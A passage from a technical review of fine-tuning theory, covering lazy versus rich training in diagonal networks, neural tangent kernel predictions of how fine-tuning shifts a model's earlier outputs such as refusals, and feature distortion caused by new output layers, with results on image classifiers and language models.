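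Between the extremes, λ controls how ℓ-order trades off against dependence. At λ = 0, a new coefficient as large as the pretrained one, with c close to zero and γ = 0, gives an ℓ-order of about 1.89 and a dependence of about −0.89. At λ = −0.99, they are about 1.23 and −0.23.

The best mixture depends on the new task. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error on fresh data with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Their predictions closely matched simulations of networks with 5,000 inputs, a tenth of which mattered for the old task. When the new task used none of that tenth, the nearly sparse regime had the lowest error. When it used exactly the same inputs as the old task, the lazy regime that depends on pretraining was best. When it used only a small part of them, the intermediate regime was best, because the network had to reuse some inherited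 features and discard most of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection. A developer would therefore need to know how the tasks overlap before choosing a scale.

### Tests on image classifiers and small Transformers

Both groups tested the theory on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They pretrained the network on 98 classes and fine-tuned it to tell the remaining two apart, choosing the classes at random for each run.

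Anguita and colleagues varied the counterparts of λ, c and γ one at a time. Fine-tuned accuracy improved when they shrank the early layers relative to the last ones before pretraining, and fell when they enlarged all the weights. Shrinking the output layer after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of examples. They show these differences only as curves, without stating the gains in accuracy, and they report the number of runs inconsistently, as fifty random splits in the main text and thirty random seeds in the appendix. The direction of the effects is therefore better established than their size.

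These results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. In the diagonal network, making λ more negative helps if the new task needs a small subset of the old features and hurts if it needs them all. Anguita and colleagues did not control the overlap or the sparsity of the photograph tasks, and they suggest that this may explain some of the discrepancies between theory and experiment. If smaller early layers had lowered accuracy, the theory could have explained that too, under a different assumption about the overlap.

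They also caution that the theory does not include ResNet-18's many layers, nonlinearities, skip connections or batch normalization. Batch normalization is especially problematic because it rescales each layer's activations. Multiplying the weights before it by a constant hardly changes the network's output, but it changes how large a given training step is relative to the weights, so shrinking the weights partly acts like raising the learning rate.

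Lippl and Lindsey tried a simpler intervention that requires only a trained checkpoint. They multiplied all the weights by one constant after pretraining. Constants below 1 improved ResNet-18's accuracy on the new classes, and further experiments with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, supported this. Anguita and colleagues repeated the intervention and also saw an improvement, but at different values of the constant, which they attribute to different training settings.

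The same rescaling did not help a Vision Transformer, an image classifier whose architecture is closer to that of a language model. Its accuracy fell whether its weights were scaled up or down. To find out why, Lippl and Lindsey measured how many dimensions the network's internal activations occupied before and after fine-tuning, and how many dimensions were shared. In the intermediate regime, the activations should occupy fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those should be inherited from the pretrained network. ResNet-18 showed this pattern only after its weights were scaled down, while the Vision Transformer showed it without any rescaling. The Vision Transformer may already have been at a good point on the trade-off, which would explain why scaling in either direction lowered accuracy. Lippl and Lindsey acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why the two architectures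 differ, so the right scaling constant has to be found by trial and error.

In Lippl and Lindsey's experiments, small networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, could pick out a sparse subset of inherited features without any rescaling. The theory accounts for this, but they call it a "postdiction" because they had seen the result before deriving the formula.

In the test closest to a language model, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a Transformer with a single hidden layer on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number (the modulus). They pretrained it for a million steps on the moduli 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it for 32,000 steps on each of nine moduli: the original three, three that shared a prime factor with them, such as 55, and three that didn't, such as 49. Over 25 random seeds, networks whose embedding layer (the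 layer that turns symbols into lists of numbers) started with smaller weights generally had lower error after fine-tuning. Moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, as one would expect if the network reuses features tied to particular primes. Anguita and colleagues trained with Adam, so the benefit of a small first layer doesn't seem to require plain gradient descent.

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) goes beyond diagonal networks with a theory of infinitely wide networks that can learn features during both pretraining and fine-tuning. This theory also predicts when pretraining improves performance on the new task, which is a question about reuse.

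### Reuse without retention

The reset limits what the theory of Anguita and colleagues can predict about survival, because a network that outputs zero for every input has lost its old behavior before fine-tuning begins. The theory describes how the remaining features help with the next task. This suits an image classifier with a new output layer, but a chat model keeps its output layer and still has its refusals when fine-tuning begins.

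Suppose the network in the one-example problem keeps its pretrained coefficients, (1, 0.1), instead of resetting them. Its first output on the new example, (1, 2), is then 1.2, which needs only a small correction. With balanced layers, fine-tuning ends at about (0.85, 0.07), compared with (0.67, 0.16) after a reset. On the input (2, −1), which is orthogonal to the new example, the output falls from 1.9 to about 1.6 without the reset and to about 1.2 with it.

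Declèves and colleagues, whose network keeps its pretrained output, point out that after a reset the penalty is the same for β and −β, so fine-tuning can reverse the effect of an inherited feature with no extra penalty. A feature that used to make an answer less likely could then make it more likely and still count as reused. Without the reset, the penalty discourages such reversals.

Lazy training does not guarantee retention even when there is no reset. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) includes an idealized model in which the features stay fixed and fine-tuning adjusts only the readout, starting from its pretrained values. The model is pretrained to predict symbols generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on data that omit some of the grammar's rules. Fine-tuning moves the predicted probabilities toward those of the narrower data, so the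 model assigns lower probability to symbols that depended on the omitted rules.

Still, less feature change usually means less forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) measured this in image classifiers that learned several tasks in a row. A single number controlled feature learning, from near 0 for lazy training to 1 for rich training. Raising it divides the network's output by a larger constant and increases the learning rate to match, so the features have to change more to produce the same output. When the network trained on all ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photograph collection at once, more feature learning always lowered the error. When it learned the classes in successive groups, forgetting stayed low up to a value of about 0.1 and then rose steeply. The average error over all the groups was also lowest near 0.1, because networks below that value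 learned the new classes less well.

This threshold helps settle an older dispute about whether larger networks forget less. Graldi and colleagues found that widening a network reduced forgetting under a conventional scaling of the weights, which makes wide networks lazier, but not under a scaling that keeps feature learning constant. This suggests that larger networks forget less only when their size also makes their features change less. However, the networks started from random weights and the threshold depends on the data, so the value of 0.1 may not apply to pretrained networks or other datasets.

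No published experiment seems to have rescaled a pretrained language model's weights, or changed the balance between its layers, and then measured what fine-tuning preserves. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) examines rebalancing after pretraining in linear networks. It notes that a LoRA adapter places a two-layer linear network inside a language model, so the theory of layer balance should be relevant there, but it leaves how balance affects fine-tuning performance to later work. In slides for an August 2026 talk on the theory of Anguita and colleagues, Clémentine Dominé, one of its senior authors, still listed as an open question whether anyone can measure ℓ-order and pretraining dependence in large networks.

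The nearest evidence comes from varying the learning rate instead. Earlier theoretical work on diagonal networks found that large steps act much like smaller starting weights, pushing training toward the rich regime. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* shows how this affects retention in a diagonal network with 100 coefficients that keeps its pretrained output. Large steps erased many of the features that only the old task needed, while small steps fitted the new task and stayed closer to the pretrained coefficients.

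The paper then fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, on conversations from Anthropic's collection of human preference data. It compared runs at the same training loss, so that no run had simply learned more than another. Higher learning rates lowered the models' scores on six tests of general ability and rotated the main directions of their internal activations further from those of the base model. This fits the lazy and rich account, because more feature change went together with more forgetting. But the experiment changed the learning rate, not the starting weights, so it leaves open whether a developer could get the same protection by rescaling a checkpoint before release.

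## When fine-tuning behaves like a linear model around its starting weights

In a linear model, the overlap between two inputs determines how much training on one changes the output on the other. Inputs to a neural network have no such fixed overlap, but the network's outputs change almost linearly with its weights if a training step is small enough. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, uses this near-linearity to predict how far each output will move.

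### The first-order rule

Let f(x; θ) be a single output of the network for the input x, such as its score for one answer. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) lists how steeply that output rises with each weight. The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients at the starting weights θ₀:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a training example x, and let ℓ′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is ℓ′∇f(x), so the weights change by −ηℓ′∇f(x). Now consider a probe input p, which is not in the training data. The output on p changes by approximately the inner product of ∇f(p) with the change in the weights, so

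Δf(p) ≈ −η × K(p, x) × ℓ′

With a learning rate of 0.1, a kernel value K(p, x) of 0.3 and a derivative of −2, the output on the probe rises by 0.06. The derivative is negative because a higher output on the training example would lower the loss. If K(x, x) is 1, the output on the training example rises by 0.2 in the same step. If K(p, x) is zero, the predicted change on the probe is zero, however large the training error.

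For the linear model w · x, the gradient is x itself, so the NTK is the ordinary inner product and the rule is exact. With more layers, the kernel also depends on the weights. For the network v × w × x, it is (v² + w²)xx′. This equals 8xx′ when both weights are 2 and 17xx′ when w = 4 and v = 1, although the output is 4x in both cases. Two checkpoints with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to the same training step.

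Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the rule to language models. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The kernel becomes a table with an entry for each pair of tokens, showing how a push on one token's logit for the training input changes another token's logit for the probe. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a refusal can become less likely even if its logit doesn't change. For example, if a model begins its answer with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, raising the logit of "Sure" by 1 lowers the probability of refusal to 77%. A refusal is therefore protected only if the kernel entries for competing tokens are also near zero.

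Whole responses are harder to analyze because they consist of many tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the rule only to the first token of the response.

### From one step to a whole run

If the kernel keeps its starting values throughout training, the changes from successive steps simply add up. With squared error and enough training to remove it, the final output on a probe is

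f(p) = f₀(p) + K(p, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the starting network, X stands for all the training inputs and Y for their correct outputs. In the example above, the output on the single training input has to rise by 2, so the output on the probe ends up 0.6 higher. A probe whose kernel value is zero with every training example keeps its old output. This is the nearest-solution result for linear models again, with gradients in place of inputs.

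In this regime, the gradients at the starting checkpoint determine which old outputs can change, and the errors on the new data determine how much. A developer who has the new data could calculate both before training. Some researchers use gradients in a similar way to predict which harmless data will weaken refusals.

The kernel is also symmetric, meaning K(p, x) equals K(x, p). *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) includes a symmetry theorem of this kind in its study of models that handle both text and images. Because of this symmetry, the new examples most likely to disturb the old behavior are those whose outputs would change most if the model trained on the old behavior instead. A search for these examples can therefore start from the old behavior.

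The kernel of a pretrained model can be large for two inputs with opposite meanings. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) compared the gradients for facts and their negations in language models with 4 to 30 billion weights. Raising a model's score for a fact should lower its score for the negation. This would require the two gradients to point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, but the measured similarity was about 0.85. If the two gradients have equal length, a small step that raises the score of the fact by 1 also raises the score of its negation by 0.85. Although the comparison used only the gradients for the last block of layers and the output layer, reading the new data is probably a poor way to judge which old answers will survive fine-tuning.

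### The first tests on language models

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in infinitely wide networks that start from suitably scaled random weights. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to pretrained weights, which are not random. They say a model shows kernel behavior if each training step changes its outputs almost linearly and its gradients stay close to their values before training. They prove that both conditions hold in the limit of infinite width if the task is "natural" for the pretrained model, meaning that a wide enough model would solve it without any fine-tuning. The weights then need to move only slightly, because the model has little left to learn.

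The right prompt can make a task natural. To classify film reviews, for example, a developer can add a new output layer, or can append "It was" and a blank to each review and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". The prompt turns the task into the fill-in-the-blank exercise used in pretraining. On tasks where predictions from the starting kernel came within 3 points of real fine-tuning with a prompt, the kernel's predictions fell up to 16 points short of real fine-tuning with a new output layer.

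Malladi and colleagues tested 14 tasks on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights. They gave it 16 or 64 examples of each label and repeated every test on five random samples. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per label:

| Task | Fine-tuning with SGD | Prediction from the starting kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3% | 93.7% |
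| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel could solve 12 of the 14 tasks about as well as fine-tuning, and 8 of those consistently showed kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, and the one for SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences when the answer was "Maybe". Poor prompts don't fully explain the failures, because the kernel could often solve two other sentence-pair tasks on which the pretrained model did little better than chance.

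The criteria for kernel behavior were also loose. A run met the linearity condition if the linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the limit on changes in the kernel was generous. The experiments measured accuracy only on the new task, so they don't show whether the kernel can predict what happens to old behavior.

Malladi and colleagues also used the kernel to explain why LoRA works. At LoRA's usual starting values, only B has a nonzero gradient, GAᵀ, where A is random and G is the gradient for the frozen matrix W. Multiplying by a random matrix approximately preserves inner products if the rank is large enough. With suitable scaling, LoRA therefore has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and training follows nearly the same path. The theorem explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning shows kernel behavior.

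If LoRA and full fine-tuning had the same kernel, they would disturb old outputs equally for the same progress on the new data. In the experiments reviewed in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, LoRA preserved more pretrained knowledge. Either LoRA learned less of the new task in those experiments, or the theorem didn't apply because the ranks were too small or the kernel changed too much.

### Tests on larger models

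More recent measurements suggest that adapter training on large models is often close to linear. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, fine-tuned Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion weights on 50 random combinations of three language tasks. A linear extrapolation from the starting gradients predicted the final outputs with an error below 1% of the output for ordinary adapters and below 3% for adapters on models with compressed weights. They could also estimate the loss after fine-tuning to within 5% without doing the fine-tuning. In Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, LoRA adapters moved by 0.12% to 0.16% of the size of the full model's weights. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) likewise reports negligible errors for models of 7 to 34 billion weights.

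These percentages may overstate how well the approximation predicts forgetting, because Li, Zhang and colleagues divided the error by the size of the output rather than the size of its change. If an output starts at 10 and ends at 10.2, and the linear prediction is 10.1, the error is about 1% of the output but half of the change. A small change in an output can also reverse a choice between two answers with nearly equal scores.

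In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuning more linear by penalizing distance from the starting weights, as L2-SP does. They trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base and measured the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of a linearized model. On SST-2, their strongest penalty reduced the distance the weights moved by 88%, from 2.52 to 0.29, but reduced the gap by only 39%, from 2.79 to 1.71. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weaker penalties left accuracy the same or slightly higher, but most made the gap larger than with no penalty. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the strongest penalty reduced the distance by 71% and the gap by 28%.

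If curvature were the only source of error, the gap should have shrunk roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. Some of the remaining gap may come from the comparison itself, because the linearized model's weights follow a different path. Still, these results don't support the idea that a model becomes predictable just by staying near its starting point.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict how well a model would learn a new task. They calculated it on only 32 examples and took its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after a small correction. When this number is high, training fits some patterns in the data far more slowly than others. With the same layers trained each time, the condition numbers for four datasets ranged from about 10 to 2,320, and accuracy fell with each increase, from 89.5% to 73.3%. The condition number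 was much less useful for choosing which layers to train. On CoLA, it varied fivefold between choices, while accuracy stayed between 73.2% and 73.4%. It also can't predict how much old behavior is forgotten, because that depends on the kernel between new and old examples, and this kernel compares new examples only with each other.

### What breaks the approximation

The first-order rule ignores curvature, which matters more as steps get larger. For example, the network v × w × x outputs 4 when both weights are 2 and x = 1. Suppose the correct output is 3 and the loss is half the squared error. For one training step with a learning rate of 0.01, the rule predicts that the output will change by −0.08, and it actually changes by −0.0796. With a rate of 0.1, the prediction is −0.8 and the actual change is −0.76. Making the step ten times as large makes the prediction error a hundred times as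 large. The formula in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* has the same kind of error term, which grows with the square of the learning rate. Chang and colleagues also checked the linear approximation on language models and found it useful in practice for small changes to the weights.

The learning rate that gives the best accuracy can be too high for fine-tuning to behave like a linear model. Malladi and colleagues found that, with Adam as the optimizer, the kernel solved the AG News task but fine-tuning did not show kernel behavior. Their explanation is that a very low rate would have been enough to learn the task, but the most accurate rate was higher and changed the model in more complicated ways.

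Long training is a problem for the linear approximation even when every step is small. In the toy network, the kernel value for x = 1 falls from 8 to 6.48 after a single step at rate 0.1, so a second prediction from the starting kernel would be 23% too large. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the real and linearized models, but for a given penalty this limit grows in proportion to training time. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in pretrained Transformers that are wide enough, but doesn't establish that any particular model is wide enough.

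Ren and Sutherland therefore make a weaker assumption for language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during training. Small influences can then accumulate in the same direction. They propose that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from the training answer to another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the framework at length, uses the kernel to study local changes and acknowledges that it captures feature learning poorly in networks of ordinary width.

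Converting logits to probabilities can also cause side effects that the kernel alone doesn't show. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer to another, partly by lowering the probability of the rejected one. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a training step of size 1 lowers the log probability of the third. If each logit responds only to its own gradient, the logits change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9, and the new probabilities are about 83%, 14% and 2%. The second answer becomes less likely even though the step targeted only the third. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why long DPO runs can make even the preferred answers less likely.

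The kernel itself also changes when training alters the network's features. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared ordinary training of an image classifier with a nearly linear version, which they made by multiplying every change in the output by 100 and dividing the learning rate by 10,000. The linear version's kernel hardly changed, while the ordinary network's kernel turned steadily away from its starting direction. When 15% of the training images had wrong labels, the ordinary network learned the correct labels first and learned few of the wrong ones until late in training. The linear version learned both kinds together for much more of the run. These networks started from random weights, so their features had further to move than a pretrained model's would.

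Pretrained language models seem to have steadier kernels. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changed in size during fine-tuning, but its full table of values kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the starting table. But this measure can miss the changes that matter most for forgetting. For example, two inputs might each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0 with each other. If the value between them rises to 0.1, training on one input now affects the other, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new tables is still 0.995.

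Adaptive optimizers require a different kernel altogether. Early in training at a low learning rate, Adam behaves much like the simplified sign method. Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel for this method is

K(p, x) = ∇f(p) · sign(∇f(x))

This explains why training a linear model on (3, 1) with the sign method changed its output on (1, −3). The ordinary kernel is zero for these two inputs, but the sign kernel is (1, −3) · (1, 1) = −2. The sign kernel also isn't symmetric, so the effect of new data on an old behavior can differ from the effect of the old data on the new behavior. Littwin and Yang showed in 2023 that, in the general case with large batches, no kernel can describe Adam later in training.

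### Kernels that change with the data

Yang and Hu argued in 2021 that networks in the kernel regime learn no features, because the change in each neuron's activity shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi dispute this in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025). In their experiments on wide networks with random starting weights, the change in each neuron became negligible, but the combined change in the last hidden layer did not. For example, the combined change has a length of 1 whether 10,000 neurons each change by 0.01 or a million neurons each change by 0.001.

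The two sides partly measure different things. If each of the layer's 10,000 neurons has a typical activity of 1, the layer's activity vector has a length of 100, so a change of length 1 is only 1% but can still produce a new output. The first-order rule requires only that the gradients stay nearly constant, so whether this change counts as feature learning makes little difference to the rule.

A network whose features change more during training can still end up as a kernel predictor. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive such kernels for infinitely wide networks and find that they give lower error on new data than the fixed kernels of lazy training. But these kernels depend on the training data, so the starting weights alone don't determine them.

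Their later work on transfer learning follows the kernel through pretraining and into fine-tuning. In the simplest case, a linear network first learns a task that depends on a single direction u, a vector of length 1, from unlimited data. Lauditi and colleagues show that its kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + χ(u · x)(u · x′)

where χ is zero after lazy pretraining and increases with the amount of feature learning. This helps with related tasks. If the new task is identical to the old one and has half as many examples as input dimensions, fine-tuning only the output layer gives an error of 0.22 when χ is 1, compared with 0.5 when χ is 0. With limited pretraining data, the kernel also picks up directions that are just noise, and fine-tuning can then do worse than training from scratch. Extremely rich pretraining leaves a single direction, so the output layer can learn only the part of the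 new task that lies along it.

Under the same kernel, rich pretraining could make an old behavior more vulnerable to new data that share its main features. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, so in a one-layer linear model, training on one doesn't change the output on the other. But if u is (1, 0), this kernel's value between them is χ instead of zero. By the first-order rule, training on one then changes the output on the other, because both contain the feature that pretraining strengthened.

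When fine-tuning changes the features, Lauditi and colleagues have to track the kernel step by step. They simulated a network that first learned a linear function from 1,000 examples and then the square of that function from 100. More feature learning in the second stage sped up early progress but caused more forgetting of the old features. An intermediate amount kept both the new error and the forgetting low. The starting kernel alone is not enough to predict this forgetting, because the kernel keeps changing as the network learns the new task.

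## How a new output layer distorts inherited features

A new output layer usually makes large errors at the start of fine-tuning, because its random weights bear no relation to the features below them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that these errors can harm a network's performance on inputs unlike the new training data, even if the inherited features were ideal for the task. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer on frozen features.

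### The mechanism in a small network

In a simple example, a linear network has two inputs and the output v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the correct output for the new task is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The inherited weights therefore need no change, and the new output weight v only has to reach 2. Fine-tuning starts with v at zero and uses a single training input, (1, 0), whose correct output is 2.

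If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δv = −η × error × b₁

Δb₁ = −η × error × v

Δb₂ = 0

where the error is the output minus the correct output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves v to 0.2 and leaves b₁ alone, because v was zero. The second step moves v to 0.38 and b₁ to 1.036. Both keep growing until their product is 2, while b₂ never changes because x₂ is zero in the training data.

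With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends with b₁ at about 1.60 and v at about 1.25. That gives the right answer on (1, 0). But the output on (0, 1) still depends on the old b₂, and v is too small to give the right answer there.

| Training method | b₁ | b₂ | v | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
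| Output layer trained to v = 1.5, then full fine-tuning | 1.21 | 1 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.65 |
| Output layer trained to v = 2, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The feature for (0, 1) is unchanged, but it no longer matches the feature for (1, 0), and the same output layer is applied to both. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never exceeds 1.25 during training. If v reached 2 along the same path, b₁ would be about 2.24 and the output on the training input would be 4.47.

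Their theorem extends this argument to linear networks with many inputs and features. If the inherited features are nearly right and the test inputs include directions missing from the training data, the error of full fine-tuning on those inputs stays above a lower bound throughout training. This bound grows with the initial mismatch between the new output layer and the ideal one. They propose training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the small network, v already equals 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to change b₁.

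### Ten tests on image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of image collections. They trained a classifier on one kind of image, then measured its accuracy on new images of the same kind (in-distribution) and on images of a different kind (out-of-distribution). In Living-17, for example, the bear class contained black and sloth bears in training, and brown and polar bears in the out-of-distribution test. Each cell below gives in-distribution accuracy, then out-of-distribution accuracy, in percent.

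| Training and test images | Full fine-tuning | Output layer only | Output layer, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes) | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| DomainNet (sketches to other styles) | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
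| FMoW (satellite images, new continents) | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 81.7 / 71.5 | 79.7 / 69.7 | 81.7 / 71.6 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R | 81.7 / 52.4 | 79.7 / 70.6 | 81.7 / 72.9 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 / 40.5 | 79.7 / 46.4 | 81.7 / 48.4 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A | 81.7 / 27.8 | 79.7 / 45.7 | 81.7 / 49.1 |
| Average | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

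On out-of-distribution data, full fine-tuning beat training the output layer alone only for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to resemble the original datasets. The two-stage method had the best out-of-distribution accuracy on nine of the ten pairs, and on the tenth, Entity-30, it fell short by no more than the margin of error. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution images to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

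The feature measurements support the theory less clearly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. So in a real network, out-of-distribution features aren't left behind the way b₂ is. The two-stage method moved both groups by only about 0.001, as predicted.

The advantage of training only the output layer also depends on the checkpoint. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better on Living-17, both in distribution (96% against 92%) and out of distribution (71% against 66%). All of these figures measure reuse of the pretrained features, not whether the network could still do its old task.

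### How much error to leave

If training the output layer first removed all the error, the features could not adapt to the new task. Ren, Guo and colleagues argue in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) that some adaptation usually helps, because pretrained features rarely suit a new task perfectly. They write each change in the features as a product of three factors: the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the layers below, a term set by the output layer's weights, and the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. The average size of this gap at the start of full fine-tuning, which they call the initial energy, limits how far the features can move. With two classes, the energy is 0.71 if the network assigns the right class a probability of 50%, and 0.07 if it assigns 95%.

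This limit is loose and relies on approximations, but it suggests that a developer can control how much the features change by adjusting the length of the first stage. Ren and colleagues varied that length from zero to 200 passes over the data. In all ten combinations of checkpoint and new task they tabulated, an intermediate length gave the highest test accuracy, beating the better of the two extremes by 0.1 to 3.0 points. For example, one ImageNet checkpoint tested on flower photographs reached 77.0% with no first stage, 84.9% after 200 passes and 86.8% at the best length in between.

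They also swapped output layers between small networks that had started full fine-tuning with different amounts of error. Networks that had started with an untrained or barely trained output layer worked poorly with the other networks' output layers, while the output layers of the rest were largely interchangeable. An old output layer would presumably also stop working after large feature changes, but this experiment didn't include one.

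The size of the error can't be the whole explanation. Features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 suited the flower images poorly, and an output layer trained for 200 passes on those frozen features reached only 7% training accuracy. Although much of the error remained, full fine-tuning from that point gave only 44.0% accuracy, compared with 60.7% from a random output layer.

### The size of the output weights

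Long training of the output layer also enlarges its weights, which may be part of the reason. Once a classifier gets most answers right, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the classifier's scores, and with frozen features only the output layer can change to do this. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) measured the effect on RoBERTa-base. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, training only the output layer increased the norm (overall size) of its weights from 0.78 to 31.0, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.78.

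With larger output weights, a smaller change in the features produces the same change in the output, as with a large readout scale γ in diagonal networks. On RTE, the features changed by 21.6 in full fine-tuning and by 4.7 in the two-stage method. Tomihari and Sato rescaled the output weights before the second stage and found that larger weights almost always led to less feature change. With output weights of equal size, the two-stage method still changed the features less, so the smaller initial error matters too.

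Larger weights can make a model overconfident. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 90%, it is right 90% of the time. On RTE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same for the two-stage method (21.7 points) and full fine-tuning (21.2 points), but the largest gap at any confidence level was clearly worse for the two-stage method, at 64.0 points against 53.1. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant chosen on separate data, cut the average gaps to 5.5 and 5.1 points and the largest gaps to 13.9 and 25.9 points, respectively. This scaling doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the miscalibration is easy to repair.

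### Does training the output layer first prevent distortion?

*Proxy-FDA* (2025) describes training the output layer, either alone or before full fine-tuning, as a common remedy for vision models that lose out-of-distribution accuracy. More recent theory suggests that training the output layer first and then the whole network may only delay the damage. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) simulated a network that already had 20 of the 21 features it needed. While the output layer trains alone, its weights on the 20 old features shift to compensate for the missing one. Those weights must shift back when the network learns the last feature, and by then the old features can change too.

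To measure the damage, they retrained the output layer on the old task and recorded the remaining error, which is a closer measure of retention than accuracy on the new task. By this measure, the two-stage method damaged the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Using a much higher learning rate for the output layer than for the layers below preserved the old features, as did an L2-SP penalty on the lower layer, but both methods needed many more passes over the data.

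Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on Living-17, where the two-stage method beat both a higher output-layer learning rate and explicit penalties. The difference may come from when training stopped. They used accuracy on separate images to decide when to stop, while in the simulation the two-stage method did well at first and got worse later.

Distortion occurs in some checkpoints but not others. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a probe on frozen features in models of brain recordings. EEGPT did worse with full fine-tuning in 19 of 24 conditions, by an average of 5.1 points across all 24, while CBraMod did better in 19 of 25. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to the new output layer but doesn't test the two-stage remedy.

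### New modules on larger models

The clearest parallel in larger models comes from robotics, where developers often take a model pretrained on images and text and attach a new module that outputs continuous movements. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that gradients from this randomly initialized module made robots worse at following spoken or written commands. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of trash instead.

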